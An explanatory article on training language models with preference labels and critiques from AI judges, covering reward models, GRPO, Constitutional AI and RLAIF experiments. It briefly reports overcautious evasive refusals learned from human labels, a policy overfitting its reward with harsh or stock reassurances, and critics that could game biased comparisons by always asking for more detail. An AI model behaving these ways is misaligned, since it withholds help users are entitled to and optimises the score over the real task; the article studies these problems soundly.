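# Training language models on preferences labelled by AI judges

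## How comparisons between answers train a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word from large amounts of text, which makes it fluent but not reliably helpful or safe. Developers therefore train it further on judgements of its answers. When people supply the judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI's InstructGPT made widely known in 2022. At the end of that year, developers also began to use judgements from a second language model, called an LLM judge, which reads a question with one or more answers and returns a choice, a score or a written criticism. Most of the training process is the same whether the judge is a person or a model, and its smallest unit is one prompt with two answers.

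### From a choice to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave their opinions of answers by 21 language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model from Google, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advises checking a current source. The label marks GPT-4's answer as the better one, but the pair doesn't record why. The reason could be the right name, the caveat, or simply that the answer is a full sentence instead of two words.

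The model being trained is called the policy. It gives every possible answer to a prompt a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the tokens before it. Training moves probability from some answers to others. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect good answers and adjust the model until it gives each successive token in them a higher probability. But someone has to write those answers, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is no single correct answer to write. Choosing between two drafts is often much easier than writing an ideal one, which is the main reason Liu and colleagues give for collecting comparisons.

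A pair covers only the two answers in it, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number for whatever the policy writes next. A reward model supplies that number. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by swapping the layer that predicts the next token for one that outputs a single score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons, ties these scores to choices:

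P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose Ramaphosa 82% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. That loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose Ramaphosa and 1.70 if the labeller chose Zuma. A Zuma choice would change the scores much more, and would move them towards each other.

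The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both does not change the probabilities, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. The two probabilities always add up to one, which leaves no room for a tie, so developers who use this basic form have to drop tied pairs or force a choice. The formula also assumes that all the labels reflect one common scale of quality, which is doubtful when they come from a crowd of people who want different things. A single LLM judge comes closer to meeting that assumption, but the reward model then learns that judge's scale.

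### Training the policy against the score

With a reward model in hand, the obvious goal is a policy whose answers score as high as possible. The trouble is that the reward model is an estimate, fitted to a limited set of pairs, and a policy that chases the estimate will drift towards answers unlike any in that set, where the scores are least trustworthy. The standard objective therefore has a brake:

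maximise, on average over prompts x: E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, y is an answer sampled from it, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, typically the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which averages, over the policy's own answers, the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The penalty is zero if the policy has not changed. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model.

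The exact solution of this problem, which Liu and colleagues write out, shows how much β matters. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 1.5. With β at 1, the optimal policy favours the better-scoring answer by about 4.5 to one, the same odds as in the Bradley-Terry prediction above. With β at 0.1, the odds are more than three million to one. When β is small enough, a small error in the reward can therefore determine nearly everything the policy writes.

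Developers can't compute that solution directly, because doing so would involve every possible answer, so they approach it in steps. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in early RLHF, samples answers from the current policy and compares their rewards with the predictions of a separate value model. It then makes answers more probable if their rewards were higher than predicted and less probable if they were lower. PPO also clips each update so that no single batch of answers can change the policy abruptly.

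Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 2, 5, 5 and 8, training makes the answer that scored 8 more probable and the one that scored 2 less probable, and leaves the other two roughly unchanged. DeepSeek applied GRPO to mathematics, where a program can check the result, but the same calculation works equally well on scores from a judge.

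### What a judge reads and what it returns

An LLM judge is usually an ordinary language model given a prompt that contains instructions, the user's question and the answer or answers to assess. The prompt sometimes also includes a reference solution or a rubric (a list of criteria to check one by one). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the formats that later work still uses largely unchanged.

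In the pairwise format, the judge reads two answers and returns "A", "B" or a tie. Prompts for this vary widely. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judges, includes one that asks for the preferred answer with no explanation, and another that has the judge write its own answer first and analyse both candidates before giving a verdict. Pairwise verdicts have the form that preference pairs need, but the number of comparisons grows quickly if every answer is compared with every other, from six for four answers to 120 for sixteen. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also lists a listwise format, in which the judge evaluates a whole set of answers at once.

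The judge can instead score each answer separately, say from 1 to 10, so sixteen answers need sixteen calls. But two answers of slightly different quality often get the same score. Zheng and colleagues turned GPT-4's single scores into choices and compared them with GPT-4's own pairwise verdicts on the first question of each conversation. The two matched in 97% of cases where neither produced a tie, but in only 70% when ties were counted.

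Token probabilities recover some of the lost detail. Before a judge prints a score, it computes a probability for every token it could print. Suppose it puts 0.5 on "7", 0.4 on "8" and 0.1 on "9" for one answer, and 0.6 on "7" and 0.4 on "6" for another. The judge would most likely print 7 for both, but weighting each score by its probability gives expected scores of 7.6 and 6.6. Using the probabilities of the letters in a pairwise verdict likewise gives a graded preference instead of only a choice. Both methods require access to the probabilities, which anyone running an open model has but some commercial services withhold.

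A critique is the most informative output because it can identify what to change. It can also contain errors that a score alone wouldn't reveal. Zheng and colleagues reproduce GPT-4's judgement of two answers about how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. GPT-4 fairly criticized one answer for repetition and missing examples, and praised the other as relevant and accurate. But the praised answer states that these purchases may raise interest rates on mortgages and car loans, when they normally lower them.

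A reference solution helps a judge check the content of answers. GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 gradings. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate call, then showing it that solution as a reference, reduced them to 3. GPT-4 could evidently solve most of these problems, but seeing the wrong answer misled it.

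### Why developers turned to AI labels

Cost and speed were the first reasons for using AI judges. The 2023 study needed 58 human labellers, most of them graduate students, to produce around 3,000 votes, and a training set may need tens of thousands. The gap between humans and models is wider for expert work. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, someone from the relevant occupation took over an hour on average to make a single comparison, while a model takes seconds or minutes.

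Consistency is the other attraction of AI judges, though a more doubtful one. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people and two current models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, compare research ideas in 150 pairs. The two models agreed 82.0% of the time, while two human annotators agreed only 44.0% of the time. Consistent labels are easier for a reward model to fit, but they can be consistently wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a case in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Judges also have systematic biases, such as favouring longer answers, and repeating the judgement does not remove them.

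### How far judges agree with people

The result that did most to win acceptance for AI labels comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and had both GPT-4 and 58 human labellers compare them. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human in 85% of cases, while two humans agreed with each other in 81%. Both figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. When these are included and counted as ties, agreement is 66% between GPT-4 and a human and 63% between two humans, where random choice would give 33%. The 85% is therefore based on 859 of 1,343 votes, those in which both GPT-4 and the human preferred one answer.

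Agreement also depends on how much the compared models differ in quality. It rose from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models far apart. The lower figure is probably the relevant one for training, because two answers sampled from the same policy tend to be close in quality.

The human choices were not entirely firm either. When labellers disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed something they had missed, or its fluent explanations may just have persuaded them.

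A later measurement on the same benchmark is less favourable to AI judges. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 67% agreement with humans for GPT-4 and 72% for the newer open model Qwen 3, compared with 83% between humans. The GPT-4 figure is close to the 2023 result that includes ties, and the human figure is close to the one that excludes them, so some of the gap may come from how ties were handled. *Rating Roulette* also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.48 between humans and 0.43 for Qwen 3, both of which are low.

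Whether newer judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other varies by task. In *GDPval*, a grader trained for the purpose agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. On the research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Claude Opus 4.8 matched annotators exactly in 65.0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 63.7%, while annotators matched each other in 44.0%. Each model chose the opposite option from the annotators in at most 10% of cases. Most disagreements were over whether there was a difference at all.

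AI judges do better on narrow questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether a response broke one specific rule and agreed with people 86.7% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another (88.9%). AI judges do far worse at predicting personal taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted which of two answers a particular user would prefer, given stored memories about that user. It was right for 58.1% of 291 pairs, and always guessing the more common label would have been right for 55.0%.

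AI judges still handle ties badly. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, found that only one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more accurate than always guessing the most common label, by 68.8% to 66.0%. Human labellers had called most pairs tied on safety and truthfulness, but the judges kept naming a winner. Because of this, three of them were right just 6% of the time on safety in Yoruba. A preference dataset built from such verdicts would contain winners for many pairs that people considered tied, and the Bradley-Terry formula would fit a difference in reward to each of those pairs.

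How often AI judges agree with people varies by task. An 85% agreement rate on one task is little evidence of the rate on another, so a developer who wants to know the rate for a new task has to collect some human labels and compare them with the judge's.

### From verdict to training

A judge's verdict can reach the policy by three routes.

- As supervised examples. The judge scores a batch of answers and the developer keeps the best for fine-tuning, or the judge writes a critique, a model revises the answer accordingly, and the revision becomes the training text. The policy learns only from the text that survives.
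- As preference pairs. The verdict marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The pairs can train a reward model, or they can train the policy directly through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a classification loss that needs no separate reward model. The judge can finish its work before training starts.
- As rewards. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) feeds PPO or GRPO with scores that come either from a reward model fitted to the judge's verdicts or from the judge itself. If the judge scores directly, it has to run on every new answer throughout training, which costs more computation but keeps the feedback on what the policy currently writes.

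## Written principles, AI critiques and revised answers

In December 2022, the AI company Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a method that turns AI feedback into both supervised examples and rewards. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label which answers were harmful. They wrote a short list of principles in plain English, called a constitution, and had language models apply it.

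Bai and colleagues had found two problems with human labels. Nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out what a model will learn from them as a whole. The labels had also made Anthropic's earlier assistant evasive, because crowdworkers had rewarded canned replies such as "I can't answer that". After one objectionable question, the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers wanted a model that declines and explains why.

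### Critique, revision and fine-tuning

The first stage starts with a model that Anthropic had trained on human preferences for helpfulness alone, so it complies with most harmful requests. In the paper's main example, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a fictitious app called VeryEasyHack. The same model then receives an instruction to identify ways in which its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. It writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. When instructed to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, strongly advises against it and warns of legal trouble.

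Each principle consists of a request for a critique and a matching request for a revision. The researchers wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and drew one at random for each round of critique and revision. Every prompt went through four rounds. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers put a few worked examples before each request.

The researchers had 182,831 provocative prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. Four revisions per prompt gave about 731,000 revised answers. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on all of these answers, but not on the critiques, and added the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests so that the new model would stay useful. The new model learned to write something like the revised answer at the first attempt.

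Most of the improvement came from the first revision. A preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) gave later revisions increasingly high scores for harmlessness but lower scores for helpfulness. Using more principles made no clear difference to the harmlessness scores, but it made the revisions more varied. Small models produced less harmful revisions if they wrote a critique first, while large models did about as well when asked directly for a revision. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they might show what the model was reacting to.

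### Comparisons under a principle

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each provocative prompt. A separate model, usually one that has only been pretrained, acts as the judge. It reads the conversation, the two answers labelled (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles for comparing them. Under one principle, the better answer is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for the two letters, rescaled to add up to one, become the label, for example 0.8 for (A) and 0.2 for (B).

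Soft labels limit how far training pushes two scores apart. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss on a single pair is lowest when the sigmoid of the score difference equals the label. With a label of 0.8, that happens at a difference of about 1.4, whereas with a label of 1 the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

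They also tried a judge that reasoned step by step before choosing. Reasoning made large judges clearly more accurate on 438 test comparisons the team had written. But a judge whose reasoning has just favoured (A) puts nearly all its probability on (A), so the labels were close to 0 or 1. The researchers clamped the labels between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the target difference at about 0.4. Without the clamp, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

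The AI judge labelled the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, while people labelled the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. The researchers trained one preference model on both sets, then used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. People had also written the principles and the worked examples, and the helpful model that produced the first revisions had been trained on human preferences.

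### What the crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers tested the models by talking to two at a time and choosing the better answer at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, which the researchers converted into Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. After the first stage, the constitutional model was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than a model trained with RLHF on both qualities, and it was less helpful than either. After the second stage, it was more harmless than both RLHF models, with only a small loss of helpfulness. Having the judge reason step by step made the final model slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. Neither version was often evasive.

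The comparison with RLHF was not quite even. In these tests, crowdworkers were told to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human labels used to train the RLHF model predated that instruction and had probably favoured evasion. Part of the constitutional model's lead may therefore come from a better description of what Anthropic wanted, which new human labels could also have reflected. The experiment still shows that AI labels were good enough to train a markedly less harmful model.

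It also produced an early case of a policy overfitting to its reward. After too much reinforcement learning, the model became harsh or added stock reassurances to most of its answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly rejected the idea, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen. Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help.

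### Three uses for one critique

The wifi example contains an original answer, a critique and a revision, and a developer can use them in at least three ways.

Bai and colleagues used supervised learning to train the model to respond to the user's question with the revised answer. Nothing in the training text marks the recommendation of VeryEasyHack as a mistake, so that recommendation becomes less likely only because other answers become more likely.

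A developer could instead make a preference pair, with the revision as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one, and train directly on the contrast between them. No judge has to compare the two because the revision is assumed to be better, but that assumption can be wrong. The answers also differ in ways unrelated to hacking. The original opens with "Sure thing", so the policy might partly learn to avoid cheerful openings. *Constitutional AI* used a different kind of pair, in which both answers were fresh samples and the judge had to choose between them.

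The critique can also guide a new attempt during reinforcement learning. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the wifi question, all with hacking advice, and each gets a reward of 0. Under GRPO, their average is also 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group. The judge then criticises one answer, and the policy tries again with the critique in its prompt. This time it declines and gets a reward of 1. The average of the five rewards is 0.2, so the new answer is 0.8 above average and the others are 0.2 below. The update makes the new answer more probable given the question alone, because an ordinary user won't supply a critique.

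### From written comments to better summaries

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, measured the effect of written feedback. An early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 summarised Reddit posts, and human annotators described the most important shortcoming of each summary. The model wrote five new versions based on this comment. The same model then judged how likely each version was to have incorporated the feedback, and the researchers kept the one it rated highest. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 5,000 of the selected summaries.

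Other people then compared each model's summaries with summaries written by humans. They preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries 31.3% of the time, against 22.5% for the model that wrote the first drafts. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on human-written summaries gave 28.9%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the fine-tuned model's lead over the one trained on human-written summaries could be chance. The researchers also trained a reward model on ordinary comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the fine-tuned model. That raised the win rate to 50.8%, which suggests that models learn partly different things from comments and comparisons.

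The comments accounted for only part of the improvement. When the model was simply told to improve its summary, people preferred the new version to the old one 59.4% of the time. This rose to 63.9% with a comment and to 69.1% with the judge's selection. The comments did steer the revisions, which addressed the annotator's main point 49.6% of the time with a comment and 30.8% without one. The judge was a weak selector. On a separate set of posts, its choice beat a random one 56.0% of the time, while the longest version beat a random one 65.0% of the time.

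Smaller models could at first hardly use feedback. When told to delete particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got the result exactly right 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version. Smaller models have since become able to use feedback, and the main experiments with critiques in 2025 used models of seven or eight billion parameters.

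### What a critique adds to a score

A reward of 0 for a long solution shows only that something is wrong. Written feedback "can localize an error, name a violated constraint, or suggest a fix" (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*). *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an idealised calculation of how much this could help. If a solution has six steps with ten options each, there are a million possible solutions, and a model rewarded only for the final result might have to try most of them. A critic that always identified the first wrong step would reduce the search to about 60 tries, ten for each step, but real critics miss errors.

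Their experiments support a weaker version of the claim. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards until it stopped improving. It still failed all four attempts at 29% of the training questions. They then gave the model a comment on its failed solutions to those questions and let it try again. It succeeded on 7.1% of the questions when told only that its solution was incorrect, 6.9% when also given the correct final answer, and 55.4% when given a step-by-step critique. The model needed an account of where its reasoning had gone wrong, although a detailed critique can also give away part of the solution.

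Zhang and colleagues then trained on such second attempts, as in the wifi example. The policy revises its answers only if every first attempt at a question has failed. With critiques from GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.1% on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, compared with 42.7% for the best method without critiques. Nearly two thirds of that difference comes from one test, the AMC 2023 mathematics competition, where the score rose from 40.0% to 62.5%. The score fell slightly on two of the other tests.

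The researchers also added the parts of the method one at a time. Including one critique-guided revision raised the average by 0.6 points, and choosing better revisions added another 0.7. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from giving extra weight to tokens that appeared in successful revisions but to which the policy still assigned low probability. The critiques supplied those unfamiliar solutions, but the gain depended on the extra weighting. Fine-tuning on correct revisions without reinforcement learning did much worse, at 35.2%.

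Song and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to whole conversations, each made up of an answer, feedback and a second answer. The policy learned to follow the critiques, so its second answers improved, but its first answers hardly did. To improve those, they trained the policy to produce the second answer directly from the original question.

Song and colleagues compare each second attempt with the average score of the first attempts, because comparing it with the average of the second attempts would teach the policy nothing when they all succeed. Suppose one of four first attempts is correct and, after feedback, all four second attempts are. Each second attempt then scores 0.75 above the first-attempt average of 0.25, but 0 above the second-attempt average. Such groups would be common with good feedback. If each second attempt has a 95% chance of success, all of them will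 succeed in about two thirds of groups of eight. Song and colleagues also train the policy to predict the critique, so that it can criticise its own drafts when no judge is available. Both methods beat standard GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

Feedback can also target particular parts of an answer, whereas a single score applies to the whole answer. *Text2Grad* (2025) matches each phrase of a critique to the words it refers to and turns the matches into separate rewards. If a judge praises an answer's first paragraph but finds a false date in the second, training can change the date without discouraging the first paragraph.

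### When a wrong critique does harm

AI critiques contain many errors. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), which trains models to write critiques instead of copying good answers, found inaccuracies in roughly 20% of a sample of 50 critiques by GPT-4o. Some faulted correct steps and others missed mistakes. The critiques are the training text in this method, so the model learns to reproduce their errors.

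A wrong critique may do no harm if the model is trained on the revision. Bai and colleagues found that their model's criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. This is not very surprising. The instructions presupposed a fault in the answer, which probably encouraged exaggeration, but they also made clear what a better answer should leave out.

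The paper's longest example shows how an error can go undetected. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model gives advice. The first revision declines and suggests food banks. The second critique calls this answer "perfect", but the procedure requires another revision. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be "too intense for young children", though nobody has mentioned children. The fourth revision therefore leaves out that theft is illegal. It still advises against stealing, so little harm is done, but no step in the procedure checks whether the change is an improvement.

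The danger is greater if a critic rejects a correct answer and the policy replaces it with a wrong one. Critique-GRPO limits this risk by revising answers only after every first attempt has failed. But Zhang and colleagues also describe a version in which the critique's final verdict sets the reward. If the critic accepted a wrong solution, training would then make that solution more likely.

Other researchers judge a critique by the revision it leads to. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) trains a strong model with a weaker critic and keeps a critique only if the strong model's revised answer is correct. It also uses a rubric to remove vague or irrelevant critiques, because the strong model might have corrected its answer without their help. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses a similar test to train the critic. If three of the four revisions based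 on a critique are preferred to the original answer, the critic earns a reward of 0.75. This works well only if the comparisons are sound. If they favoured longer answers, for example, critics would be rewarded for always asking for more detail.

The evidence on models that criticise themselves is mixed. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, models that criticised and revised their own answers consistently did worse than models that answered directly. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-8B, which averaged 68.1% after training with its own critiques and 63.8% after standard GRPO. The results may differ because the models used their critiques at different stages. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, a bad critique could spoil the final answer. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the model used critiques only to make new attempts during training, and each attempt received a reward before the policy learned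 from it.

### Constitutions as a source of training data

Anthropic's constitution has changed a great deal since 2022. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which came out in January and lists several Claude models among its authors, explains at length the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its assistant, Claude. In its announcement, Anthropic contrasted this document with the earlier list of standalone principles and argued that a model needs to understand the reasons behind a rule to apply it sensibly in new situations.

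The announcement also describes how Anthropic uses the constitution in training. Claude uses it to write conversations where the constitution might be relevant, answers in line with the constitution's values, and material that helps future models learn the constitution. Claude also produces "rankings of possible responses", which continue the AI comparisons of 2022. Anthropic did not give quantities for any of these, or explain whether the rankings train a preference model or the policy directly, or how much human labelling remains.

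Anthropic later tested three kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5: training on synthetic documents based on the constitution, supervised training on answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning on varied tasks. All three helped reduce misaligned behaviour in unfamiliar tests that gave the models a chance to misbehave.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) follows a similar sequence with its own constitution. Claude Opus 4.6 writes documents that describe the rules in various settings. Claude Opus 4.8 writes questions to which one of the rules applies, and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b answers them with the constitution in its instructions. The researchers keep only answers whose text and reasoning both follow the constitution. They remove the constitution from the instructions before fine-tuning, so that the model learns to behave as if it were still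 in them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checks new answers against the constitution and supplies the reward for 60 steps of GRPO, without the separate preference model that the 2022 method puts between the judge and the policy.

Constitutions can also describe a personality. For *Open Character Training* (2025), researchers wrote constitutions by hand for 11 personas and used them to produce preference pairs for DPO. They then used supervised fine-tuning on texts in which the model reflects on its own character. The models were small and open, with four to eight billion parameters.

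A long constitution makes verdicts harder to trace. In 2022, each comparison depended on one short principle, so a developer could look there for the sentence that led to a strange label. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) uses a revision of Claude's constitution with 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens. Claude Opus 5 reads all of it when it drafts, rewrites and scores stories for the training data, but only the relevant section when it writes or rewrites an answer. Because one model does all of this work, it may misread a passage of the constitution in the same way when writing a text and when scoring it. People or a different model could find such errors by checking a sample of the scores.

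## AI labels replace human labels in reinforcement learning

*Constitutional AI* used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, so it couldn't show how the two kinds of label compare on the same task. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), which Google researchers first released in 2023, made that comparison. The researchers took answer pairs that people had already labelled, had a language model label them again, and trained a policy on each set of labels.

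The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless replies. The judge was the large version of Google's PaLM 2, which had been trained to follow instructions but not specifically to judge. The policies and reward models started from the much smaller PaLM 2 XS.

### How the judge labels a pair

The prompt opens with a preamble describing the task. The short version only asks which summary is better, while the detailed version defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as the instructions for human labellers do. A few worked examples may follow. The prompt then presents the Reddit post and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2, and ends with "Preferred Summary=" for the judge to complete.

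When the judge reasons before choosing, labelling takes two steps. The researchers first ask the judge to explain which summary is better. They then add its explanation to the prompt, followed by an unfinished line for the judge to complete with "1" or "2". They turn the probabilities of those two answers into a soft label, as in *Constitutional AI*.

The order of the answers affects the judge's verdict, so the researchers run the judge again with the answers swapped and average the results. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. The soft label for A is then 0.7. If a judge gave 0.9 to whichever answer came first, A would get 0.9 and then 0.1, for an average of 0.5. Swapping can cancel a false preference caused by order, but it doesn't determine which answer is better.

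Position bias matters most for small judges. When shown each pair of responses in both orders, the large PaLM 2 chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, usually the first. PaLM 2 XS did so for 56% of pairs, almost always choosing the second.

With the best prompt for each task, the large judge agreed with the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. Asking the judge for its reasoning usually helped a little. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness, and including eight of them cut agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 randomly sampled explanations also made the labels worse.

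An earlier study estimated that human labellers agreed with one another 73–77% of the time on the summary data, below the judge's 78.0%. But Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on summary pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident, so the comparison overstates how well the judge does relative to humans.

### Training a reward model on a soft label

Let p be the reward model's predicted probability that A is better, under the Bradley-Terry formula. With a soft label of 0.7, the loss is:

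loss = −0.7 × log(p) − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

If the two scores are equal, p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when p is 0.7, a score difference of about 0.85. If the difference grows to 2, p is 0.88 and the loss rises to 0.73, so training pulls the scores back together. Rounding the label up to 1 would make the pair count the same as one where the judge was 99% sure.

The researchers then trained the policy with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO, and added a KL penalty. They used the same procedure with the reward model trained on human labels.

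### What human raters preferred

Raters ranked answers from several policies to the same prompt, without ties. For each pair of policies, the table shows how often raters preferred the first. RLAIF and RLHF policies both tended to write longer answers than the SFT model, so the researchers also estimated win rates for answers of equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries at equal length | Helpful replies | Helpful replies at equal length |
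|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

RLAIF and RLHF did about equally well against the SFT model, and the small differences between them were not statistically significant. Length explained more than half of their advantage over the SFT model on summaries, but little of it on helpful replies.

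Raters judged the harmlessness of each reply separately. They rated 64% of the SFT model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 88% for RLAIF. This was the only task on which AI labels clearly did better than human ones. The measure doesn't account for helpfulness, so a policy that refused every request could score 100%.

Reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, by about 2 to 8 percentage points depending on the task. On summaries, they were right 74.2% of the time, against 79.3% for the model trained on human labels. Yet raters liked the resulting policies equally. A separate experiment suggests even more strongly that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much raters will like the policy. The detailed prompt with reasoning produced a less accurate reward model than the short prompt, but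 raters preferred the policy trained with that reward model 59% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on human and AI labels together. The resulting policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same experiment, so adding AI labels gave no measurable improvement.

### A smaller judge and a direct reward

When the judge is much larger than the policy, RLAIF may work partly by passing the large model's knowledge to the small one. To test this, the researchers had PaLM 2 XS, which is the same size as the policy, label the summaries. It agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, but raters still preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 68% of the time. The large judge's policy was preferred 71% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

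Such weak labels can work because random errors partly cancel over tens of thousands of pairs, though errors that all point the same way do not. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), which considers AI labels alongside human ones, defines bias as any difference between the judge's probability of preferring an answer and people's. Adding more AI labels would only make the reward model learn that difference more precisely.

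Lee and colleagues also tried dropping the reward model, whose scores can become less reliable as the policy changes. In direct RLAIF, the judge instead rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the judge's expected score, rescaled to between −1 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, expected scores of 7.6 and 6.6 become rewards of about 0.47 and 0.24.

With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, direct RLAIF beat the SFT model on 74% of summaries, or 65% at equal length. It beat the policy trained on PaLM 2 XS's pairwise labels 60% of the time, or 56% at equal length. On helpful replies, direct RLAIF beat the SFT model 66% of the time, even though the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

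The researchers credit this to the lack of a reward model, but the judge also scored single answers instead of choosing between two, which may have helped by itself. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared the two formats on the same three tasks, using human choices as the standard. When Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, scored answers separately, the higher score matched the human choice for 79% of summary pairs, 74% of helpfulness pairs and 82% of harmlessness pairs. When it chose between two answers, its choice matched the human one for 73%, 68% and 60%.

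The pairwise figures average the judge's agreement across the two orders. Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities before choosing a winner, which might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) also found higher agreement when the judge scored each response separately. These results give some reason to doubt the pairwise format as a default, at least for judges with strong position bias.

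### What "on par" means here

The experiments show that a developer could replace the human labels in these datasets without raters noticing a loss in quality. Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair cost $0.06 with AI and $0.67 with humans, using 2023 prices for GPT-4 and excluding the cost of training annotators or setting up the judge.

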